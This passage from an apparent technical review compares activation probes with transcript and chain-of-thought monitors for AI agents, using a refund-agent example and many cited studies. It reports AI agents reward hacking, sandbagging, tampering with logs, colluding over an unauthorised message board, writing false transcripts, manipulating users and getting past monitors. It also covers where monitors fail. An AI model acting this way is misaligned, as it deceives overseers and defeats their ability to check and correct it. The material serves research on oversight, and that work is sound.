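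The post's explanation for the Gemma-2 result is that the difference of means includes every average difference between the two groups, such as formality or sentence length, and ablating it may mostly remove incidental differences such as these. When the post's author first removed the direction of greatest variation within the groups, ablation lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. This is informal work on two behaviours, but it shows how much the fitting method can affect a causal test.

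If ablating a probe's direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property, because removing one direction may not remove all the information about it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which an activation stores the same value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Ablation leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe stops working, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate, and so can the model.

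Jiang found this pattern in small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In every case tested, a probe refitted after the ablation recovered its original accuracy, even where removing the direction had reduced the model's accuracy on the task by nearly a third. The size of the effect therefore didn't show whether the model needed the information, because the ablation had not removed it.

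In a stronger test, the researcher fits a probe, deletes its direction from the activations, fits another probe to what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used the general approach of removing a property from the activations and measuring the change in behaviour. Jiang added a comparison with random sets of directions of the same size. In two small pretrained models, removing the full set of probe directions lowered accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the random sets lowered it by less than 3%. In one of these models, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by only 0.02% on a task where removing the full set eliminated nearly all of it.

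Even this test covers only information that a linear probe can read, and later layers may rebuild what the researcher removed. The layer where a probe reads information best may also not be the layer where the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the tokens for the objects affected the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count well from the same tokens, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

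### What a change in behaviour leaves open

Kwon's probe detected with perfect accuracy whether the sender wanted recognition, yet Qwen2.5-3B still offered unrequested feedback about 35% of the time when the sender did. Steering with the difference of means at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, didn't change this. Steering with a logistic regression direction at layer 30 raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%. Kwon didn't test whether the new layer or the new fitting method caused the improvement.

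The direction at layer 30 may not represent "the sender wants recognition", because a direction that meant "be encouraging" or "avoid criticism" would have the same effect on these messages. Kwon found that the direction was almost perpendicular to one for offering feedback, which counts against the simplest alternative. Steering at the strength that worked best could also make the model ignore an explicit request, but that might happen whichever of these meanings the direction has.

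The same problem would arise if adding the "wrong amount" direction made the refund agent stop and ask for approval. The direction might represent a wrong amount, a large amount or caution in general. Adding a large multiple of the direction may also produce activations that never occur in normal use, in which case the researcher can learn little about the agent's ordinary behaviour from its reaction.

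To choose between the names, the researcher has to find cases where the names imply different results. A direction for wrong amounts should make the agent recheck the price without changing how it handles other decisions. A direction for large amounts should respond to a refund of 3,000 euros even when that amount is correct. A direction for caution should also make the agent hesitate before deleting a file. If the results fit only the first description, the label "wrong amounts" is justified for the cases tested, though a description nobody has thought of could fit them equally well.

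## Monitoring tool calls, outputs and written reasoning

If the shop in the refund example rents its model from another company, it can't run any of these tests, because it never receives the activations. It does have a record of what its agent read, wrote and did. That record can range from a server log to a full transcript with the chain of thought, and each addition lets a monitor answer more questions about the agent.

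### The 300-euro refund at five levels

Suppose the agent looked up order 4417 before it issued the refund. The table shows what each level of the record would contain. A monitor at one level normally also has access to the levels above it.

| Record | Contents in the refund case | What a fixed rule can check | What needs a language model as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| System logs | The agent's server contacted the payment provider at 14:02 and the request succeeded | Unknown destinations, missing permissions, unusual numbers of requests | Little, beyond explaining an odd sequence of events |
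| Tool names and arguments | `issue_refund`, order 4417, amount 300 | Format, permitted tools, a maximum amount | Whether the call makes sense at this point in the task |
| Tool results | The lookup returned a price of 30, and the refund tool confirmed 300 | Whether the refund exceeds the price | Whether a result contains a hidden instruction |
| Messages | The shop's policy, the complaint and the agent's reply | Exact phrases, and numbers in expected places | What the customer asked for, and whether the reply is accurate |
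| Chain of thought | "The parcel is lost, and the policy allows a refund" | Words on a list | A plan, a misunderstanding or a reason for the amount |

This refund looks like any other in the system logs, which are better at revealing cruder misbehaviour. *Rogue AI Agents*, an opinion piece by an interpretability researcher, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which standard security monitoring caught an agent that had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, invented identities to influence a human maintainer and then tried to hide what it had done.

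At the next level, the call uses a permitted tool and passes the format check. A 250-euro refund limit would stop it, but would also hold up a correct refund for a 280-euro coat and allow a 60-euro refund on a 30-euro order.

A rule that compares the refund with the price catches the mistake. The rule should take the price from the shop's database, since the agent may have looked up the wrong order. Someone has to think of the rule in advance and write a version for every tool that moves money. The rule would still miss a refund of exactly 30 euros for a parcel that had arrived.

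Comparing the call with the customer's request also catches the mistake. A fixed rule can do this if the customer entered the amount in a form field. In a free-text complaint, the customer might write "thirty euros", or mention the price, the postage and an earlier order in one sentence, and a language model is much better than a fixed rule at working out which amount is relevant. The model can also compare the call with the agent's reply. If the agent told the customer that it had refunded 30 euros, the reply is false, but the agent might have added a zero to the call by mistake and written the reply in good faith.

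So both comparisons show that the amount is wrong, but not whether the agent meant to pay it. The chain of thought could help. "The price is 3000 cents, so 300 euros" would point to an arithmetic error, and "the shop won't notice a bit extra" to a deliberate overpayment. But the agent wrote only that the parcel was lost and that the policy allowed a refund, which fits either explanation.

### Combining rules with a reader

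To build such a monitor, the shop first needs a record from which it can reconstruct each run. The program that runs the tools should log each call with its exact arguments, time, result and run identifier. Otherwise nobody can tell which lookup came before which payment.

Fixed rules can check every tool call before it runs. They take almost no compute, give the same result for the same call, and make it clear why a call was flagged. But they cover only what their author anticipated.

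A language model can read the remaining cases, or all of them if the shop can afford it. Its prompt should include the shop's policy, the transcript and a specific question, such as "Did the agent refund more than the customer paid? Quote the lines that support your answer." The quoted lines let a person check the answer in seconds. For a numerical score, the builder can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no", as McKenzie and colleagues did with their prompted monitors.

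The reader has weaknesses that a rule lacks. It can misread a long transcript, and its answer may depend on how the question is worded. It also processes the customer's text the same way the agent does, so an instruction hidden in a complaint might influence both, but it wouldn't change the result of a rule that compares 300 with 30.

Some problems appear only over many steps. For example, forty refunds of 30 euros to one account in a night would stand out, even if each refund looked normal by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of whole runs, among other changes.

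### Measuring what a monitor can infer

To compare how useful tool calls, outputs and written reasoning are to a monitor, a researcher needs cases where the truth about the agent is known. OpenAI assembled such cases for its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The paper defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a property of interest about an agent's behaviour. It depends on both the agent and the monitor, since a clearer record from the agent or a better monitor can improve the prediction.

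The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and they establish the truth in different ways:

- **Intervention evaluations** change something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to find evidence in the record that the change affected the agent's behaviour.
- **Process evaluations** use problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the agent took.
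- **Outcome-property evaluations** use a property of the output that researchers can check independently. An example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call the measure g-mean². The G-mean of a classifier is usually the geometric mean of its recall and the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm, so its square is

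$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and flipping a coin gives 0.25. Unlike AUROC, the measure describes the monitor at one threshold. It also weights the two rates equally, which may not suit a company with thousands of harmless calls for every bad one.

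Interventions need a correction, because the agent might have behaved the same way without the change. Suppose that an agent picks answer B in 20% of runs without a hint and in 80% with a hint that points to B. The total effect of the hint is 60 percentage points, so only

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.2}{0.8} = 75\%$$

of the B answers in the second group are attributable to it. Even a perfect monitor shouldn't find evidence of the hint's influence in the other 25%. The intervention version of g-mean² takes this ratio into account.

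The estimated effect can also be pure noise. OpenAI ran each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. If the agent has a 50% chance of picking B in both conditions, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The change will seem to have a positive effect on roughly half of such problems, and a monitor will score poorly for not detecting an influence that never existed.

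The original paper kept every problem with a positive estimated effect. Guan and colleagues later changed the rule to keep only problems whose estimated effect is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. They select problems using 18 of the 30 runs in each condition and compute the score from the other 12. Using the same runs for both steps would favour problems whose effects were overestimated by chance.

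The new rule changed one of the paper's results. Monitorability on a sandbagging test had appeared to fall late in a large training run. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about training step 600 onward, too few for OpenAI to report a score. The model had mostly not been sandbagging on the problems that produced the apparent fall, so there was little for the monitor to detect.

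### What the chain of thought adds

Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than action-only monitors in almost every setting OpenAI studied. This agrees with an earlier paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for reward hacking by models such as o3-mini in coding tasks. They also found that GPT-4o, a weaker model, could monitor o3-mini effectively. That matters for oversight because there may be no equally strong and trustworthy model to monitor the strongest available agent.

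Some of the advantage comes from the questions in the suite. In an intervention evaluation, the monitor has to determine why the agent's behaviour changed, and in a process evaluation, how the agent reached its answer. The agent could answer B whether it used the hint or ignored it, so an action-only monitor has very little evidence. The comparison is fairer for outcome properties such as reward hacking, where the agent's code may contain the evidence. In the refund example, the call and the price are enough to detect the wrong amount, and the chain of thought would mainly help explain it.

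In OpenAI's tests with o4-mini as the agent, letting the monitor reason for longer also improved its results more when it could read o4-mini's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. This is presumably because the actions contained less useful information.

Agents that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to the capability of a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model means using more computation or accepting slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, and one of them was clearly off the trend, so the exact size of the tax is uncertain.

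An overseer can also question the agent about its work afterwards, for example by asking "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" In results that OpenAI calls preliminary, this improved monitorability, especially when the agent had originally reasoned little. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the agent's answer to the follow-up question, which suggests that the models disclosed less in their answers than in their reasoning. A shop could use this method only for calls that another check has already flagged.

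The suite has gaps. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, an evaluation of whether reasoning about sycophancy is visible, though most other results were good. Agents may also recognise an artificial test and behave differently in real use. As models misbehave less in tests, researchers have fewer examples of misbehaviour to test a monitor on.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) rate the reasoning itself, so they don't need bad cases. A language model scores the chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output). The refund agent's reasoning is legible but has poor coverage, because nobody could get from it to 300 euros. The ratings were high for several frontier models on difficult benchmarks. They describe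 how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues say developers still need to test models deliberately trying to evade a monitor.

A chain of thought can leave out steps and still be useful to a monitor, as long as the monitor can fill them in. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation.

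### OpenAI's own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. These agents can reach internal systems and inspect some of the safeguards around them. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the agents' tool use and reasoning after a session ends. It looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sends suspicious cases to people.

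OpenAI's monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes. Most of the uncovered traffic came from unusual or local setups. OpenAI also ran several monitors over each session, including older models, partly in case a model was less likely to report a copy of itself.

*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the system had reviewed tens of millions of interactions without raising an alert at the highest severity level. About 1,000 alerts were of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. The real cases included agents that worked around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet or wrote instructions meant to manipulate a user. OpenAI thought the agents were too eager to finish their tasks, sometimes because the user's request had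 inadvertently encouraged it. It had found no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging in real use.

The monitor's recall is unknown because nobody knows how many bad sessions there were in total. The closest available evidence is that it flagged every case that employees had reported independently. That is reassuring, but employees mostly notice overt misconduct, and the monitor could miss the same hidden sabotage that they do. Estimating recall would require planting known bad sessions in the traffic, including some by agents trying to avoid detection. A member of the monitoring team described such testing as a high priority, which suggests that much of it remained to be done.

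Finding no scheming in the record is therefore only moderate evidence that the agents were not scheming. The evidence would be stronger if the monitor had caught nearly all of a varied set of planted cases.

### Why observable evidence is useful

A transcript monitor can flag a specific event, such as the agent paying 300 euros for an order that cost 30. The shop can check this in its accounts, and whether it happened doesn't depend on what the agent was representing internally. When a probe gives a tool call a high score, someone still has to find out what, if anything, was wrong with the call. Someone with no training in machine learning can review the transcript, disagree with the monitor and explain why to the customer.

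Transcript monitors also work on closed models. The shop can log and check each refund call whichever model produced it, and can keep its rules when it switches to another provider. But the shop may not get the full chain of thought. To compare its models with those of other developers, OpenAI chose three that give access to their full chain of thought. A firm whose provider withholds the reasoning is limited to an action-only monitor.

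After an incident, investigators can use the record to establish who did what and in which order. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to understand the agents' conduct.

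METR later argued that a thorough investigation needs more than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists its requests, which include complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff and the ability to rerun the models in similar situations. Rerunning matters because a transcript records only one run, and investigators often need to know what the agent would have done if a detail had been different.

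### What the record leaves open

The strongest evidence often arrives too late to prevent harm. Only the payment provider's confirmation proves that the shop has lost money, and by then the monitor can at best help to recover it. OpenAI's coding monitor reviewed each session after it ended, which suits finding patterns of misconduct but wouldn't have stopped a harmful command during the session. The company planned to move towards blocking actions before they run. A monitor that does this has less evidence, because it can't see the action's result, and the agent has to wait while it checks.

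The second difficulty is that one action can fit several intentions. More cases can narrow them down. If the agent also refunds 1,200 euros for an order of 120, it probably misplaces a decimal point. If it overpays only customers whose complaints contain a certain phrase, the phrase is the more likely cause. The shop could rerun the case with the price or the complaint changed and see which change corrects the amount. These checks take time, and they may still not show whether the agent has a bad habit or a bad motive.

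A model may also leave its reasoning unwritten. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons a model might write its reasoning down. One is propensity, a tendency to do so even when the model could manage without it. The other is necessity, when a task is too hard for the model to do any other way. Necessity is the better safeguard because a model can't leave out reasoning it needs. But it protects only against harm that takes substantial reasoning, and changing one number in a refund takes almost none.

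New architectures could make it harder to monitor a model's reasoning. Some models reason in vectors that they never convert into words, so there is less to read even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. *Loss of Oversight* reports that experts disagree about whether such architectures will become dominant.

### GPT-6 Astra

In 2025, OpenAI examined two of its frontier training runs and found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability, but warned that much larger runs might. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and that the model has more control over what it writes there.

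OpenAI measures how often a model follows instructions about its own chain of thought. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rate rose from 1.7% in GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% in Sol and 60.9% in Astra. Hiding anything would be much harder for a model without this ability, but having it isn't evidence of an intent to hide.

When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and in some sabotage tasks it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses in the system card that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. A model can behave better than another and still be harder to monitor, which makes its better behaviour more difficult to confirm.

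The decline also affected monitors that read tool calls and results as well as the chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting lower monitorability at most output lengths even with this full context. Actions still leave evidence, and a monitor that reads both actions and reasoning should catch many attempts at misbehaviour that the reasoning alone wouldn't reveal. Sandbagging is harder to detect because the only action is a wrong answer, and an honest failure looks the same.

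OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a demanding task inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But the range of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may be growing. In AISI's tests, it solved competition maths problems without writing any reasoning far better than earlier OpenAI models did, though some of the problems may have been in its training data, which would inflate the result. AISI also couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

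OpenAI researchers attribute the decline to the model's greater capability, not to training pressure on the chain of thought or changes to the architecture. If they are right, more capable successors will probably be even harder to monitor this way. According to the card, the results show a need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. For now, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using work in external deployment, which it says takes significant computing power.

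### When the transcript itself is wrong

All of these monitors assume that the record is accurate, but the Hugging Face incident gave a reason to doubt that. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's chief scientist and one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the joint investigation that the agents spent days trying to make the test's scorer accept cheating, partly by trying to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, communicated through an unauthorised message board.

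noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were false. This figure comes from a single incident in which agents had a strong incentive to deceive a scorer, so it isn't an estimate for agents in general. It does show that a transcript can be misleading even when nobody at the company has altered it. A monitor that works perfectly may still reach the wrong conclusion from a false record, and a researcher who uses that record to label training examples for a probe may mislabel them.

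The agent can influence some levels of the record more than others. It writes all of its chain of thought and messages, and chooses the arguments of each tool call. It should have no control over the payment provider's log or the shop's bank statement. These contain much less information about why something happened, but they provide an independent check on the rest. The shop should store its logs where the agent has no permission to write, and regularly compare the refunds in the transcripts with the money that has left its account.

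## Comparing both kinds of monitor on the same cases

A builder with access to both the activations and the transcript has to test both kinds of monitor on the same cases to find out which is better. Scores from separate studies aren't comparable, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on easy cases may be worse than a transcript monitor with 0.90 on hard ones. Even when the cases are the same, a test can still be accidentally biased towards one monitor.

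### Conditions for a fair comparison

Suppose the shop runs an open-weight model as its refund agent and compares a probe with a language model that reads the transcript. The table lists what should be the same for both monitors and how the shop could get each item wrong.

| What should match | How a mismatch could distort the result |
|---|---|
| The cases | The probe judges 500 ordinary refunds, and the text monitor judges only the 50 that staff found confusing |
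| The moment | The text monitor reads the payment confirmation, but the probe reads activations from before the call |
| The visible record | The agent's instructions contain a rule that the text monitor never receives |
| The training data | The probe learns from 5,000 labelled refunds, and the text monitor gets one paragraph of instructions |
| The budget | One monitor gets far more computing power, or raises more false alarms |

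Gao asks for similar details in any claim about an activation monitor, including what the text baseline can observe, when it has to decide, and which model, data and computing power it may use. If a probe beats a strong baseline under these conditions, Gao says the probe has "restricted predictive value", meaning that the activations helped it predict better than that particular baseline. The information may still have been in the text.

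A developer won't always want to compare monitors under matched conditions. If it can afford to run a probe on every call but a text monitor on only one call in fifty, it should compare them at those rates. The developer could use the result to choose a monitor, but not to determine whether the activations contain information that the transcript lacks.

### Why an ideal reader needs no activations

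As Gao argued, activations add no information for an overseer who has every token that the model read. With fixed weights, the model computes its activations $A$ from the text $O$, so $A = f(O)$. If a probe applies some rule $h$ to the activations, then

$$h(A) = h(f(O))$$

The right-hand side is a rule applied to the text, so the best possible reader of the text makes no more errors than the best possible probe. This holds for a probe of any size and for any target $Y$, including intentions.

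The ideal reader has to know $f$, and therefore the model's weights, which a text monitor built on another company's model doesn't have access to. A probe fitted to one agent's activations can capture how that agent tends to react, for example to a hidden instruction. A text classifier can learn this too, but it needs labelled examples of that agent's behaviour.

A probe can also help when computation is limited. Suppose the right refund depends on one price in a 200-page catalogue and two discounts. If the agent has already worked out the amount, a weighted sum of its activations may be enough to tell whether the call matches that amount. A text monitor would have to find the price and redo the calculation.

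The record may also be incomplete. Imagine 100 identical calls for 300 euros. Behind 50 of them is a chain of thought that planned an overpayment, and behind the other 50 is an arithmetic slip. An action-only monitor has the same text in every case, so it can't do better than guessing. If the activations at the call distinguish the two groups perfectly, they add one bit of information per call:

$$I(Y; A \mid O_{\text{visible}}) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

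A probe can therefore beat a text monitor because it has learned how the model tends to behave, because it uses what the model has already computed, or because the text monitor sees less of the record. More labelled examples or a stronger text monitor could remove the first two advantages, but only a fuller record could remove the third.

### Sabotage by tool-using agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their falsehood probes against action-only monitors on agents that secretly worked on a second task. They used 700 runs in SHADE-Arena and 3,140 in BashArena, two collections of simulated working environments. Every agent had a harmless main task, and in some runs it was also told to complete a side task that the user hadn't asked for. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled each step. Steps from the first side-task action onward counted as positive, while earlier steps and all steps of honest runs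 counted as negative.

After each tool call, the researchers applied the probe to one of their yes-or-no follow-up questions. The text monitors read the transcript up to the same step and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 100. One of these monitors was Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, and another was the agent's own model.

| Environment | Best probe, AUROC | Best action-only text monitor, AUROC |
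|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

These differences are small, and on SHADE-Arena the probes had the higher AUROC for only two of the three largest agents. The gap was much wider when each monitor could flag 1% of the negative steps. For the agent based on Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe's recall, the share of side-task steps it caught, was then 25 to 28 percentage points higher than Kimi K3's. EFC combines several layers and uses both the average of the activations and how they vary together across tokens. The best probe had higher recall than either text monitor on all three agents and in both environments.

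The probes and the text monitors scored fairly similar cases at similar moments, although Kimi K3 scored only every fourth step in BashArena. But they had different information. The text monitors had neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, so they presumably never saw the instruction to do the side task, whereas the agent had read it and its activations could contain it. A probe that detected only this instruction would have failed, because the instruction was also in context during the steps before the side task began, which counted as negative. But an agent that knows what the side task is can more easily recognise the actions that serve it, which can help the probe. The probe would not have this help if an agent turned to sabotage without any instruction.

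One baseline avoids this problem by asking the agent the follow-up question and comparing the probabilities it gives to admitting and denying. This self-report uses the same context as the probes, but the best probes still had higher recall at a 1% false positive rate. The extra context therefore probably doesn't explain their whole advantage.

The probes were also trained on 152,980 labelled transcripts, whereas Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model working from a prompt. Probe performance was still rising as the training set reached its full size. A text classifier trained on the same examples might have closed some of the gap with the probes, and would have been a better test of what activations add.

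The test also does not show how well Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol can detect sabotage. They did worse than the best open-weight monitors because their providers' filters blocked requests, which would also be a problem for anyone who deployed them as monitors. The team also left out monitors that read the chain of thought, because it expects such reasoning to become less informative. Where the reasoning is available and informative, a monitor that reads it is a stronger competitor to the probes than any in this test.

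The probes had failures too. Every design scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. On Qwen3.5-2B, changing the follow-up question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33, compared with at most 0.06 on the Qwen models from 9B upward. In BashArena's long runs, general questions caused false positives, so the researchers asked specifically about a "hidden side task", though a real overseer may not know what to ask about.

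### Lies that a text reader can't label

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on falsehoods whose label depends on what the model believes. In one test, they kept only the multiple-choice questions that a model had answered with the same letter in all ten runs, and added a hint that pointed to another answer. If the model switched, they counted its answer as a falsehood. They removed the reasoning before running the probe on the activations. Probes that combined many tokens matched or beat the text and self-report baselines. For Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, though, the self-report was also close to perfect, so a probe could add little.

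Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four probe designs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The probes are valuable if the overseer has only Chinese models, as the researchers assume, because those models share the censorship and wouldn't flag the false answers. But an overseer with access to a model like Claude already has a text monitor for this case, since Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the test's labels by reading the answers.

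The most demanding test used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from truthful denials of goals the models didn't have.

| Hidden-goal models | AUROC of the largest probe |
|---|---|
| Five of the eight | 0.904 to 0.997 |
| Two with goals concerning gender | 0.81 and 0.83 |
| One that secretly underperforms at maths | 0.63 |

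The median was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the self-report, which compares the model's own probabilities for admitting and denying, so the probe was no better on a typical model. The self-report takes little compute, but it depends on the model not having learned to control those probabilities.

The way the researchers chose the false denials limits what the test shows about unverbalised deception. They kept only the lies that a monitor had recognised from the chain of thought, then removed that reasoning. The answers alone did not reveal the lies, but the model had put the evidence into words in its reasoning. The test leaves out lies for which the model never wrote down any evidence, and these could be harder for a probe to detect.

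One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to customers on an enterprise plan. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with 2% false positives, when the system prompt mentioned that plan, but only 2% of them when the prompt mentioned the free plan. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, one that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. Whether or not that is right, an auditor who asks the model about its goals as a free customer will probably get no alarm from the probe.

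They explain the failure on the maths model similarly. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the model underperforming, so the model may not have represented the goal before then. This is plausible, and a separate method for reading activations supported it. But it also makes the claim that the probe detects lies hard to refute, because any missed lie can be explained by saying the model didn't believe it was lying. Even if the explanation is right, an overseer relying on the probe would still have missed the hidden goal.

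### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three strong open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) reward hacked in 50 to 96% of their runs on three common agent benchmarks. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting and monitoring models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Researchers wrote simple artificial code examples and used the difference of class means to find a direction in the model's activations that accompanies reward hacking. They then looked for ordinary internet text that scored high along that direction. One passage described computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use, and another described a program that turned aerial photographs into maps and hid information in its output to cheat. Neither passage is about a coding task, which is good evidence that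 the direction represents something like gaming a measure and not just a quirk of the training code.

A model can represent the concept of cheating because the task is full of tests and scores, so finding that representation is weak evidence that the model represents its own conduct as cheating. To distinguish the two, a researcher could compare runs on the same task in which the model did and didn't exploit the test.

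Goodfire also reports that its probes catch reward hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and that they work well beyond their training data. The first result has not been shown for the FIBS probes, which were compared only with monitors that had no chain of thought. To support that first claim, the runs that only the probe flags need independent evidence of a hack, such as code that detects the test, and the two monitors need to be compared at the same false positive rate. The rates matter because where 96% of runs contain a hack, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time and catches every hack that a more selective monitor misses.

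The definition of reward hacking also matters. Goodfire's examples include copying a memorised solution and reasoning about hidden tests. A company that only wants to stop agents from tampering with tests might regard some of these runs as harmless, and would need to measure how well the probe detects tampering specifically.

### Nine questions about a chain of thought

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks to find out whether any method can learn more from a chain of thought than a language model does by reading it. They compared GPT-5.2, with and without a few labelled examples, against three kinds of probe and TF-IDF, the word-count classifier. On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or word-count classifier beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor. They tested every method on familiar data and on shifted data, where the training examples came from a different subject or source than the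 test examples.

Most of the results are in g-mean², where a coin flip scores 0.25. On average over seven of the tasks, each probe and the word-count classifier did better than every GPT-5.2 monitor on shifted data. However, the results varied so much between tasks that this average is little help in predicting results on a new task.

The probes most clearly outperformed the behaviour monitors at predicting when Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning. Qwen often reaches an answer and then checks it repeatedly, in one case 13 times without changing it. The monitors got the reasoning up to some point and had to predict whether it would end within the next 100 tokens. To label each example, the researchers had Qwen continue from that point 50 times and kept only the examples where at least 45 continuations had the same outcome. They also balanced the examples by length, because long chains of thought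 are more likely to be near their end.

All the probes had AUROCs above 0.90 on shifted data. GPT-5.2's g-mean² was below that of a coin flip, mainly because it nearly always predicted that Qwen was about to stop. With confidence scores, it predicted this for 93% of the shifted examples, though Qwen was about to stop in only half of them. The mistake is understandable because every example ended just before Qwen stated an answer, which a reader unfamiliar with Qwen would take as a sign that it was about to stop.

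The word-count classifier also did far better than GPT-5.2 on this task, using the same text, so lack of access to the activations can't be the main reason GPT-5.2 failed. The probes and the word-count classifier had learned Qwen's habits from many labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 had at most a handful. Fine-tuning a language model on those examples would show whether it could match them. Ivanova and colleagues don't claim that no language model could do the task, as they tried only GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort with a few versions of the prompt.

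Probes also predicted whether Gemma 3 27B would "delete itself" better than GPT-5.2 did, but mostly because GPT-5.2's threshold was badly chosen. The researchers gave Gemma a puzzle and a command it could use to shut itself down if frustrated, then repeatedly told it that its answer was wrong. After enough rounds, Gemma often used the command. Linear probes and probes on sparse features had the best g-mean², but the probes' AUROCs were similar to those of GPT-5.2's confidence scores, so both ranked the cases about equally well.

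The language-model monitor did better on other tasks, at least on familiar data. In one, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was right, and the monitor had to tell whether the model had followed the professor or reached the answer independently. The professor was always right, so a monitor couldn't tell the two apart by looking for mistakes.

| Monitor | g-mean² on familiar questions | g-mean² on physical-reasoning questions |
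|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Of the three, only the attention probe still performed well on the new questions. It did not generalise to a new subject in a related task, where monitors had to detect whether a model had changed its judgement to agree with the user. On moral dilemmas, a linear probe scored 0.81 and GPT-5.2 with examples scored 0.83, but the probes and GPT-5.2 fell to about chance when the subject changed to sarcasm. Performance declined least for word counts. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty during its reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.83 on sarcasm, so a monitor could do well there by detecting uncertainty rather than deference.

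No method predicted well how confident Qwen would say it was in its answer, and none scored above 0.48 even on familiar data. On shifted data, the probes and word counts fell almost to zero, well below GPT-5.2. The monitors had only the chain of thought, whereas Qwen rated its confidence after seeing its visible answer without the reasoning behind it. The monitors therefore had to predict the answer and then its effect on Qwen's rating, so the test was partly based on the wrong text.

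### Before and after a tool call

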